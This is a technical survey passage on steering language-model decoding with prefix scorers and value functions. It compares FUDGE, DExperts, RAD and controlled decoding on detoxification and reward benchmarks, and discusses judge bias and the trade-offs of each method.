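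A scorer that does well on its own test data can still fail on generated text. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, give the example of a toxicity classifier trained on forum posts in which the toxic posts also tend to contain grammatical errors. The classifier may learn to rely on the errors and then accept toxic text that a language model writes in correct English. Zheng and colleagues studied classifiers that filter complete texts, but a prefix scorer trained on the same posts could learn to rely on the errors too. Training on the base model's own samples, as Yang and Klein did for couplets and topics, initially removes the mismatch between training text and generated text, but the mismatch can return because steering pushes the model towards texts it would rarely have written alone.

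### Japanese for beginners, and why ordinary classifiers fall short

FUDGE was still in use in 2025, with much larger base models. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) used it to keep a chatbot's Japanese simple enough for learners. Their base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had 72 billion parameters. The scorer, a much smaller fine-tuned ModernBERT, predicted from a prefix which of five difficulty levels the finished sentence would have. As in the original method, they trained the scorer on every prefix of each sentence, labelled with that sentence's level.

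They changed how the two models combine. The software scores only the top 50 candidates and takes a weighted average of the two models' raw scores, or logits:

$$\hat{y} = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)x$$

Here $x$ is the base model's logit for a candidate and $a$ is the scorer's logit for the target level. In the study with learners, $\lambda$ was 0.8, which reduced the base model's influence as well as increasing the scorer's. If one candidate is 100 times less likely than another under the base model, that gap shrinks to a factor of about 2.5, since $100^{0.2} \approx 2.5$. Jin and colleagues suspect that the text stayed fluent because the limit of 50 candidates had already removed the unsuitable words.

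Six university students of Japanese, most of them near beginner level, held a six-turn conversation with each of four versions of the chatbot. They understood 39.4% of the replies when a simple prompt told the model to speak at their level, and 83.3% with FUDGE. A detailed prompt reached 58.3%, as did a version that wrote five replies and chose the easiest. With the prompts alone, the language drifted back towards a near-native level during the conversation, but with FUDGE it did not. Six people and 36 replies per method are too few for a precise estimate, though the gap between 39.4% and 83.3% is large. The comparison with choosing among five replies is harder to interpret, because that version judged difficulty from word lists instead of the trained scorer.

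Jin and colleagues remark that off-the-shelf classifiers cannot serve as the predictor, because judging a finished text is a very different task from forecasting one. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason. It studies reward models, which are trained on pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people preferred. Training only on complete responses does not constrain the scores of incomplete ones. In the extreme case, a reward model could fit its training data perfectly while scoring every prefix zero, and steering with it would then change only the last token. The discriminative part of GeDi's training also leaves the scores of prefixes unconstrained.

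Rashid and colleagues' remedy resembles FUDGE's training. They treat every prefix of the preferred response as preferred over the matching prefix of the other response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that the first will lead to the better response. This probability is the pairwise counterpart of the share that FUDGE's scorer learns.

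Their experiments suggest that "cannot" is too strong in practice. Unsteered summaries of Reddit posts averaged −0.11 on a separate reward model. When both steering methods always took the highest-scoring token, steering with a reward model trained only on complete responses raised the average to 1.57, and training on prefixes raised it to 2.06. The model trained on complete responses achieved about three quarters of the prefix-trained model's improvement, so its scores for unfinished text were far from arbitrary. In English-to-German translation, it lowered the average BLEU score from 31.7 to 29.4, while the prefix-trained model raised it to 33.2. However, the margins of error are above three points, too wide to establish either change.

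## Detoxification tests: how much toxicity fell and what was lost

Krause and colleagues ran only a small detoxification test, and Yang and Klein did not run one. Comparing such methods required the same prompts and the same measure of toxicity. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) provided both, and several later papers used them.

### The prompts, the judge and the two measures

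Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each of four equal ranges of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. The resulting 100,000 prompts averaged about 12 tokens, and about 22,000 of them were toxic themselves. Some harmless prompts still led every model they tested to produce toxic text, including some that contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of".

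In the original sentences, the toxicity of the first half hardly predicts that of the second (r = −0.08). Selection probably explains part of this, since a sentence chosen for its toxicity needs only one toxic half. But the toxicity of GPT-2's continuations does depend on the prompt, with at least one of 25 continuations being toxic for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the others. A scorer trained to predict the toxicity of the second halves that people wrote would miss this difference.

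The tests measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Its score estimates the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgement and found 80% agreement on 100 texts written by GPT-2 and 88% on 100 texts written by people.

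For each prompt, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. If $s_{ij}$ is the judge's score for continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, the two measures over $N$ prompts are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j} s_{ij}\ge 0.5\right]$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst continuation for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Both depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the toxicity of a typical continuation. If every continuation had an independent 2.9% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 0.52.

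The toxicity probability therefore depends on the number of samples. Gehman and colleagues reported 0.17 for PPLM on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2. But PPLM took 14 seconds per text, so they drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. If all continuations were equally likely to be toxic, 0.17 over 10 samples would correspond to 0.37 over 25, and most of PPLM's advantage would disappear.

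### DExperts: contrasting two language models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer with two additional language models and no separate classifier. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step, all three models predict the next token, and the software combines the predictions:

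$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{-}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P$ is the base model's probability, $P^{+}$ the expert's and $P^{-}$ the anti-expert's. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2. Their example is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where "her" is a more dangerous next word than "his". If the expert gives "her" a probability of 0.1 and the anti-expert gives it 0.3, the ratio is one third, so the software multiplies the base model's probability for "her" by one ninth before rescaling. The software keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the base model's probability, so the other two models cannot introduce a word that is implausible under the base model.

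GeDi multiplies such ratios over the whole prefix, whereas DExperts uses only the newest token's ratio. With $\alpha = 1$, DExperts is equivalent to reweighting by the odds of the wanted class, $P(c)/P(\bar{c})$, instead of its probability. A prefix's odds are the previous odds multiplied by the newest token's ratio, and the previous odds cancel because they are the same for every candidate. DExperts therefore avoids the problem that made Krause and colleagues divide by length. A candidate that is a hundred times more likely under the anti-expert than under the expert gets the same penalty at the start of a text as after a long inoffensive passage.

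Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the base model. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it was so slow.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
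| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

Perplexity is computed with a larger GPT-2 model. The last column measures diversity as the number of distinct three-token sequences in a prompt's 25 continuations, divided by the length of the text. DExperts lowered the toxicity probability by 75% and GeDi by 58%, but GeDi more than doubled the perplexity. PPLM had almost no effect on toxicity. The "anti-expert only" version, which used the base model in place of the expert, still beat GeDi on toxicity but lost diversity. Generating text directly from the non-toxic expert gave a toxicity probability of 0.464, so the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert reduces toxicity far more than the expert does alone.

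The table compares complete systems, and GeDi ran with its original guide and settings, which Krause and colleagues had not tuned for this test. But model size does not explain the gap. DExperts reached a toxicity probability of 0.118 and a perplexity of 38.20 with an expert and anti-expert of 124 million parameters each, each about a third the size of GeDi's guide.

Human judges saw a smaller effect. They compared single continuations from 120 prompts, and the share of comparisons in which they rated DExperts less toxic was ten percentage points higher than the share in which they rated GPT-2 less toxic. They rated the two equally fluent. Most single continuations from GPT-2 are harmless, so judges comparing one random continuation from each model often have little toxicity to detect.

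DExperts reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level even when its expert and anti-expert were each trained on only about 650 comments. With the full training data, it cut the toxicity probability of GPT-3 Ada from 0.515 to 0.111, even though OpenAI's interface revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Generating a 20-token continuation took 0.094 seconds with GPT-2 alone, 0.276 with GeDi, 0.334 with DExperts and 25.39 with PPLM.

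### Reward-Augmented Decoding

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) went back to a separate scorer, which they call a reward model. The reward model in their method, RAD, is the smallest GPT-2 model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. They trained it on 2 million comments with toxicity labels between 0 and 1.

RAD's reward model reads from left to right, so it can store its results for the shared prefix and process only the new token of each candidate. Writing 20 tokens with 20 candidates at each step requires the reward model to process 400 tokens, compared with 4,200 if it reread the generated text for every candidate.

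The training loss covers every prefix of a comment. If the comment has $l$ tokens and the label $\hat{r}$, and the model returns $r_t$ after token $t$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat{r})^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

As in FUDGE, every prefix gets the label of the whole text, but longer prefixes get more weight. In a three-token comment, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. This makes sense because a shorter prefix gives less evidence about the label.

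Squared error is lowest at the average label, so the score has an outcome target. The weights distort that average slightly, because a given position gets more weight in a short comment than in a long one. Suppose the same four tokens open a 10-token comment labelled 1 and a 20-token comment labelled 0. The plain average is 0.5, but the weights at the fourth token are 4/55 and 4/210, so the loss there is lowest at a score of 0.79. If short comments are more often toxic than long ones with the same opening, the model will overestimate the risk at the start of a text.

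At each step, RAD scores the base model's $k$ most likely tokens and multiplies each one's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the candidate's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta = 100$, a difference of 0.01 in reward changes the relative probability of two candidates by a factor of 2.7.

Deng and Raffel used the same type of test as Liu and colleagues, again with GPT-2 Large. Because the Perspective API changes over time, they rescored the texts from PPLM, GeDi and DExperts in 2023. The three methods' perplexities are identical in both papers, so the texts were evidently the same.

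| Method | Toxicity probability, 2021 scores | Toxicity probability, 2023 scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.240 | 32.58 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.055 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.021 | 32.41 |
| RAD ($k=20$, $\beta=100$) | – | 0.005 | 13.70 |

RAD had the lowest toxicity and the lowest perplexity in this table. Some of its advantage in perplexity comes from choosing among only 20 tokens. With $k = 50$ and the same $\beta$, the perplexity was 18.97 and the toxicity probability was 0.004. Stronger steering, with $k = 20$ and $\beta = 300$, lowered the toxicity probability to 0.001 but raised perplexity to 19.97 and reduced diversity.

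The update to the judge lowered GeDi's toxicity probability from 0.217 to 0.055 for the same text. That drop is larger than the difference between GeDi and DExperts under either version of the judge. The methods kept the same ranking after the update, but their scores changed, and a score of 0.5 did not indicate the same level of toxicity in 2021 as in 2023.

RAD worked less well on LLaMA, a newer family of models. With $\beta = 100$, it lowered the toxicity probability of the 65-billion-parameter version from 0.215 to 0.081. Deng and Raffel suspect that RAD was less effective because LLaMA and the reward model split text into different tokens. They estimate that RAD adds only 3% to LLaMA's computation but multiplies GPT-2 Large's by 3.4. These estimates count arithmetic operations and leave out the time spent copying stored results. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models,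 still lists having to query the reward model for every candidate as a weakness. It describes a follow-up, ARM, that approximates the reward model so that a single query scores all the candidates.

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, had already scored every candidate token at once in another way. They gave a chatbot model with 400 million parameters a second output layer that estimates, separately for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that choosing it would keep the reply safe. They trained this layer by copying each text's label to all its tokens, and they trained the rest of the model with it, which changed the base model's weights. When the chatbot replied to toxic Wikipedia comments, a separate classifier judged 60.7% of the ordinary model's replies safe, 62.8% of FUDGE's and 90.3% of Director's. Director took 0.316 seconds per reply and FUDGE took 1.988.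 Human evaluators judged 107 of Director's 150 replies safe, compared with 54 of the ordinary model's 150. When they trained only the new layer, the classifier judged 77.5% of replies safe, which suggests that a single added layer cannot judge safety well from the features a model learns for predicting text.

### When the remaining toxicity is mostly false alarms

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) questioned what the automatic scores measure. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tested three remedies, alone and together: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering the output with a classifier, and PPLM. Combining the strictest data filter with the output filter reduced the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

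They then asked people to rate 300 continuations for each setting. Human toxicity ratings also fell, and methods with lower automatic scores generally had lower human ratings. But the two measures disagreed on texts that still scored high. People rated far fewer of the continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 as toxic than expected from the scores, and after strong detoxification most of the high-scoring texts were false alarms.

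A judge with fixed error rates would produce this pattern. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of the texts are toxic, about 17% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If steering reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, false alarms rise to about 92% of the flagged texts. Early improvements on such a test are mostly real, but later ones may come from avoiding harmless text that the judge wrongly flags. In one of the filtered models, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay".

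The test's 20-token limit caused another kind of error. It can cut a word in the middle, and if the remaining piece is "ass", the classifier may score the text as toxic. The classifier was trained on complete comments but is scoring an unfinished one. Training on prefixes, as in FUDGE and RAD, was meant to solve this problem. When Welbl and colleagues used longer continuations, the automatic scores agreed better with the human ratings.

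### Whose language became harder to write

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well models trained on filtered data could predict text about different groups. The original model predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 per token. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for actresses. Among the ethnic groups compared, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. The strictest filter removed 78% of the training documents. These results are evidence about data filtering and do not directly measure the effect of steering.

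An output filter can sharply reduce how often a model writes about a topic while barely raising its loss. If the filter lets every text through with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the loss on a document of $n$ tokens rises by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$ per token. With $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the filter could block each text about actresses with a probability of three quarters, and the model may then write about them only a quarter as often as before. Yet the loss on a 100-token document would rise by at most $\ln(4)/100$, or about 0.014, per token.

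In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured how steering methods affected perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English, on versions of the same tweets in White-Aligned English, and on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised GPT-2's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the identity mentions. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. Increasing GeDi's exponent $\omega$ raised that ratio to about 400.

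The effect on generated text is smaller than the figure of 400 suggests. With the exponent $\omega$ set to 30, as Krause and colleagues had it, a candidate scored 0.2 gets about $10^{20}$ times less weight than one scored 0.9. If one word of a 20-token tweet loses that much probability, the tweet's perplexity rises about tenfold. Xu and colleagues used an exponent of 0.3 for their main comparison because 30 made perplexity almost infinite.

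Their human ratings are better evidence. They gave each method 50 prompts in each dialect, and crowdworkers compared its continuations with GPT-2's. Every method reduced toxicity, but all stayed on topic less well when the prompt was in African-American English. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality half as often on these prompts as on the White-Aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Annotators who don't know a dialect mistake harmless comments in it for toxic ones, and many toxic comments name the minorities they attack. A scorer trained on such labels treats the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. DExperts and RAD were trained on the same public collection of comments that Xu and colleagues used. The ratio in both DExperts and GeDi penalises a dialect that is more common in the comments marked toxic.

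### Proposed fixes, and where the method stands

Xu and colleagues proposed better annotation and training methods that resist biased labels, but noted that the best debiasing methods of the time were far from perfect. Welbl and colleagues thought that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off, and recommended separate tests for different kinds of toxicity. Liu and colleagues said they ran a human evaluation because the Perspective API overestimates toxicity in text by or about minorities, but their evaluation did not compare dialects. Two years later, Deng and Raffel used only the Perspective API to measure toxicity.

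Researchers are still developing ways to detoxify text during decoding, but the newer methods don't always need a separate scorer. For each token, *DSCD* (2025) locates the language model's layers associated with toxicity and uses that information to constrain the next prediction. The paper reports that the method outperformed its baselines by nearly 12% on average, with the best fluency. *UniDetox* (2025), which presents a rival method based on further training, tested DExperts on three larger models. DExperts had succeeded on GPT-2, but it performed poorly on OPT-6.7B and better on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B.

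The original test relies on the Perspective API, which is due to shut down after December 31, 2026. After that, researchers won't be able to repeat the test exactly and will need a different toxicity scorer to evaluate new methods.

### From average toxicity to the score of one prefix

The drop in toxicity shows that the scorers rank candidates usefully, at least on average, since random scores would not consistently reduce it. It is much weaker evidence that the score of any one prefix is correct. Rescaling cancels any error that all candidates share, so RAD would write the same text if its reward model scored every candidate 0.3 too high. DExperts reduces toxicity without scoring the prefix at all.

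The average also doesn't show which prefixes a scorer gets wrong. A scorer can lower average toxicity while rating harmless African-American English as toxic. Steering away from the word "gay" may even improve the average if the judge also rates that word as toxic.

To check a prefix score directly, researchers would have the base model finish the same prefix many times, ask people to label the results, and compare the toxic share with the score. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Deng and Raffel did this. The closest figure is the reward model's mean squared error of 0.0147 on held-out comments, or a typical error of about 0.12. But people wrote those comments, so the figure does not measure how well the model predicts the toxicity of GPT-2's continuations. About 70% of the comments in the collection also had no toxic votes, so a scorer can have a low average error if it is accurate on easy,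 harmless text, even if it is far off on the few prefixes that could lead to either toxic or harmless text.

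## Controlled decoding: the prefix score as a value function

A prefix score is correct if it matches how the base model would finish the text. Mudgal and colleagues based their method, controlled decoding, on this standard. They took the idea from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions and a value function gives the reward it can expect from any position onwards. In text generation the positions are prefixes, so the value function is a prefix scorer. Mudgal and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and published the full version at ICML in 2024.

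### A reward at the end and a value at every token

A reward function $r$ rates the finished answer, and no earlier token earns anything. The value of a prefix is the average final reward when the base model writes the rest:

$$V(x_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_{1:T}) \mid x_{1:t}\,\right]$$

Sampling a thousand rollouts from a prefix and averaging their rewards would give a good estimate of the prefix's value. Doing that at every token would be far too slow, so a trained network predicts the average.

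Like FUDGE's exact scores, each value is an average of the values one token later. If $P$ is the base model's probability for the next token $z$, then

$$V(x_{1:t}) = \begin{cases} \sum_z P(z \mid x_{1:t})\,V(x_{1:t}, z) & \text{if the text is unfinished} \\ r(x_{1:t}) & \text{if it is finished} \end{cases}$$

This recursion is a Bellman identity, and with unlimited computing time one could use it to compute every value by working backwards from the finished texts.

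If the reward is 1 for a clean text and 0 for a toxic one, the value is the chance of a clean text. But the reward can be any number. Mudgal and colleagues suggest the logarithm of the probability that an answer is safe. This makes the value much more sensitive to rare, very bad endings than using the probability itself. Suppose nine rollouts in ten have a safety probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.001. The average probability is 0.89, but the average logarithm is −0.70, which corresponds to a probability of 0.50.

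### Trading reward against drift

A system that only maximised value would always pick the highest-scoring token, however strange it sounded. Mudgal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $\pi$ is the steered probability of each next token, they maximise

$$\lambda\Big[\sum_z \pi(z)\,V(x_{1:t}, z) - V(x_{1:t})\Big] - \sum_z \pi(z)\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{P(z \mid x_{1:t})}$$

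The bracket is the gain in expected reward if $\pi$ chooses one token and the base model writes everything after it. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $P$ and grows as they move apart. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much drift a given gain is worth. The best $\pi$ has a simple form:

$$\pi(z) \propto P(z \mid x_{1:t})\,e^{\lambda V(x_{1:t},\,z)}$$

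RAD's rule has the same shape, with the reward model's score in place of the value.

Applied to the three candidates from the FUDGE example, with $\lambda = 2$, the rule gives:

| Next token | Base probability | Value | $e^{2 \times \text{value}}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

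The expected value rises from 0.45 to 0.64, a gain of 0.19. Multiplying that gain by $\lambda = 2$ and subtracting the drift of 0.19 gives a net result of about 0.19. Always choosing C would raise the expected value to 0.90, but the drift would be 2.30 and the net result would be −1.40.

### Why this isn't FUDGE's rule

FUDGE gave the same candidates probabilities of 0.27, 0.53 and 0.20. The results are close only because $\lambda$ happens to be 2. FUDGE multiplies each candidate's probability by its value, so the ratio between two values matters, whereas controlled decoding depends on the difference between them. If two candidates have values of 0.01 and 0.001, FUDGE gives the better one ten times as much weight, but controlled decoding with $\lambda = 2$ gives it only 2% more. FUDGE also removes any candidate with a value of zero, while controlled decoding keeps it at 14% of the weight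 it would have had with a value of 1.

The two rules solve different problems. FUDGE samples from the base model's distribution, conditioned on the text having the attribute. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows more generally that to weight each finished text by $\tau$ relative to its base probability, a sampler should multiply each next token's probability by the average $\tau$ of the rollouts that follow. For FUDGE, $\tau$ is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 otherwise. If the aim is to trade reward $r$ against drift over the whole answer, $\tau$ is $e^{\lambda r}$, so the correct factor is the average of $e^{\lambda r}$. Controlled decoding instead raises $e$ to $\lambda$ times the average reward, which gives a smaller factor whenever the outcome is uncertain.

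*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how much this can matter, in which the model chooses between two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns a reward of 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, so the branch's value is 0.05. As $\lambda$ grows, the probability that controlled decoding goes left approaches 1. The best policy for the whole answer goes right, because steering continues after the branch is chosen and can find the path that earns 1. If the base model is equally likely to take either branch and $\lambda$ is 10, controlled decoding goes left 62% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the best whole-answer policy.

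The table shows the same contrast for A, B and C, assuming that each finished text earns either 0 or 1.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Controlled decoding, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Controlled decoding, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Whole-answer rule, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Whole-answer rule, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

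With strong steering, the whole-answer rule turns into FUDGE's, while controlled decoding moves towards always choosing C.

Mudgal and colleagues' rule is optimal for their objective, which covers one token at a time and assumes that the base model continues alone afterwards. That assumption is wrong when later tokens are steered too, but it is cautious. Zhou and colleagues' right branch is better only if later steering reliably leads to the good 5%, and with a poor scorer it might not.

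Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a one-billion-parameter scorer to guide Llama 3 8B. The base model solved 69.1%, controlled decoding 77.8% and Q♯ 78.4%, with KL divergences of 6.39 for controlled decoding and 2.65 for Q♯. On the harder MATH problems, controlled decoding scored 24.9%, slightly below the base model's 25.4%, and Q♯ scored 27.1%. Q♯ also uses a different training loss and trains on prefixes from steered texts, so the rule alone may not explain the gap. In a path-finding task where the model's first step determined the outcome, both methods reached near-perfect accuracy. The two rules should agree there because any way of averaging identical outcomes gives the same result.

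### Two ways to train the scorer

Mudgal and colleagues' preprint treats FUDGE as a competing method. The ICML version includes it as one of two ways to train the value function, under the name CD-FUDGE. The base model writes an answer, the reward function rates it, and the scorer $V_\theta$ learns to predict that rating from every prefix:

$$\ell_F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\theta(x_{1:t}) - r(x_{1:T})\big)^2$$

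CD-Q uses the recursion instead. For an unfinished prefix, the target is the scorer's own average over the next token:

$$\ell_Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\theta(x_{1:t}) - v_t\big)^2, \qquad v_t = \sum_z P(z \mid x_{1:t})\,V_\theta(x_{1:t}, z)$$

At the last token, $v_T$ is the actual reward. Training treats $v_t$ as a fixed number during each update, even though the network being trained produces it. The Q stands for the value of taking an action. Choosing a token always leads to exactly one longer prefix, so the value of the choice is the value of that prefix, as *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) notes in deriving the same kind of rule.

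Suppose the scorer rates A, B and C at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. CD-FUDGE's target for the prefix before them is 1 if the sampled text turns out clean and 0 if it doesn't. CD-Q's target is 0.45 either way. CD-FUDGE's targets are right on average but very noisy. The noise is hard to average out because a dataset usually contains only one or a few completions of each prefix, as *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out about preference data. CD-Q's targets vary much less, but they repeat the scorer's mistakes. An error that raised all three ratings by 0.1 would raise the target to 0.55. Early in training, only CD-Q's targets at the ends of texts contain useful information, which takes many updates to spread to earlier prefixes. Mudgal and colleagues suggest starting with CD-FUDGE and switching to CD-Q to speed this up.

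CD-Q can also learn from texts that the base model did not write. From a comment written by a person, CD-FUDGE learns only from how that person continued, while CD-Q weights every possible next token by the base model's probability. This would reduce the mismatch in GeDi, whose scores describe the continuations in a corpus. Some mismatch would remain, since most of those next tokens never follow the same prefix in the training texts and the scorer must estimate their values from similar prefixes.

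For CD-FUDGE, Mudgal and colleagues prove that training on the base model's own rollouts leads to the value function. The main step resembles the argument for FUDGE's labels. Over many rollouts from one prefix, the average of $r$ is $V$ by definition, so the average gradient of $\ell_F$ equals the gradient of the squared distance between $V_\theta$ and the true value. Training therefore moves in the right direction on average. To conclude that it also arrives, the theorem needs several conditions:

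- The base model itself must write the training texts.
- The loss must have a minimum and must not change too abruptly as the weights change (it must be Lipschitz).
- The average squared size of the gradient must stay below a fixed limit.
- The loss must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2 \ge \mu(\ell - \ell^{*})$ for some $\mu > 0$, where $\ell^{*}$ is the lowest possible loss. It means that the gradient vanishes only at the minimum, so training cannot get stuck elsewhere.

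The last condition isn't guaranteed to hold for a large neural network. Even when it holds, a network too small to represent the value function converges only to its closest approximation. We also can't tell from the theorem how good a particular scorer will be.

Another group applied the same theory to the same problem and arrived at nearly the same method. Their method, presented in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024), also learns the value function of a fixed base model from differences between successive predictions and uses it to guide decoding. The paper describes controlled decoding as concurrent and independent work, and names FUDGE as the closest of the earlier search methods.

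### Choosing among blocks

The value function can steer every token or choose among blocks. In blockwise selection, the base model writes $K$ independent continuations of $M$ tokens each, and the software keeps the one with the highest score:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{k \le K} V_\theta(x_{1:t}, z^{(k)})$$

This repeats until the software keeps a block that ends the answer. The scorer needs no extra training for this.

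For a 320-token answer with $M = 32$ and $K = 6$, the base model writes ten rounds of six blocks, 1,920 tokens in all, and the scorer runs 60 times. Steering every token would require scoring every candidate token at each of 320 steps. Mudgal and colleagues' scorer returns all the scores for a step in one pass, but Zhou and colleagues found that scoring the candidates separately was slightly more accurate than using a one-pass scorer. On their validation problems, separate scoring raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 66.4% to 67.4% on MATH.

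When $M$ is longer than any answer, blockwise selection becomes best-of-$K$, which generates $K$ complete answers and picks the best. Both methods generate about the same amount of text for a given $K$, but with blocks the first 32 tokens can appear as soon as their six candidates have been generated. Mudgal and colleagues note that this delay of only $M$ tokens could make the method suitable for streaming, though a block, like a token, can't be changed once it has reached the user.

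Blockwise selection requires the least of the scorer, which only has to rank candidate blocks of equal length correctly. Halving or cubing every score, for example, would not change which blocks are chosen. FUDGE needs correct ratios between scores, and token-level controlled decoding needs correct differences.

Blockwise selection can only choose among blocks the base model writes. If each sampled block has a 50% chance of being unacceptable, all six samples are unacceptable 1.6% of the time. If the chance is 99%, that rises to 94%, and the scorer can only pick the least bad block. But because each block is something the base model plausibly writes, the system is less likely to find odd text that merely scores well. The KL divergence of best-of-$K$ is about $\ln K - (K-1)/K$, or 2.93 for $K = 50$. Mudgal and colleagues apply the same formula to each block in blockwise selection, which gives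 0.96 per block for $K = 6$, or 2.88 for an answer of three blocks.

### Longer replies

Mudgal and colleagues tested the method on conversations from Reddit, with the small model PaLM 2-XXS as both the base model and the starting point for the scorers. They began with reply length because a program can measure it exactly. The reward for a reply of $T$ tokens was $\ln(T/1024)$.

Blockwise selection with $K = 6$ produced replies as long as best-of-50 did. Steering every token also lengthened replies, and in the preprint it did so with less drift than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. CD-Q's length predictions followed the true lengths more closely than CD-FUDGE's, which were noisy. Mudgal and colleagues suspected this noise was why blockwise selection worked much better with CD-Q than with CD-FUDGE in the preprint.

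Length is easy to control with this method because a reply's length is fixed at one visible moment, when the model ends it. Suppose the base model ends its reply in 30% of blocks. Only about one reply in 35 would continue past ten blocks, so a sample of 50 complete replies would include one that long only about three quarters of the time. With six candidates per block, all six would end the reply less than once in a thousand blocks, so the scorer only has to avoid the candidates that end it.

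### Helpful and harmless replies

For helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of replies in which people had marked the better one. A larger model then compared the steered replies with the base model's. Steering every token improved the replies only a little. Blockwise selection improved them more, and larger blocks worked better than small ones. In the preprint's test on safety alone, blockwise selection also helped substantially but did not match best-of-$K$.

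The prefix scorers were not very accurate. Given two finished replies, the reward model picked the one that people preferred with an accuracy of 0.709 on test data, while the two prefix scorers reached 0.629 and 0.631. Guessing would score 0.5, so the prefix scorers had only about three fifths of the reward model's advantage over chance. The replies were complete, and the correct value of a complete reply is its reward, so the scorers must have lost accuracy in training rather than from the uncertainty of unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues attributed a similar gap in the preprint to noisy training data. They also called the test necessary but not sufficient, since a scorer that does well on finished replies may still do badly on prefixes.

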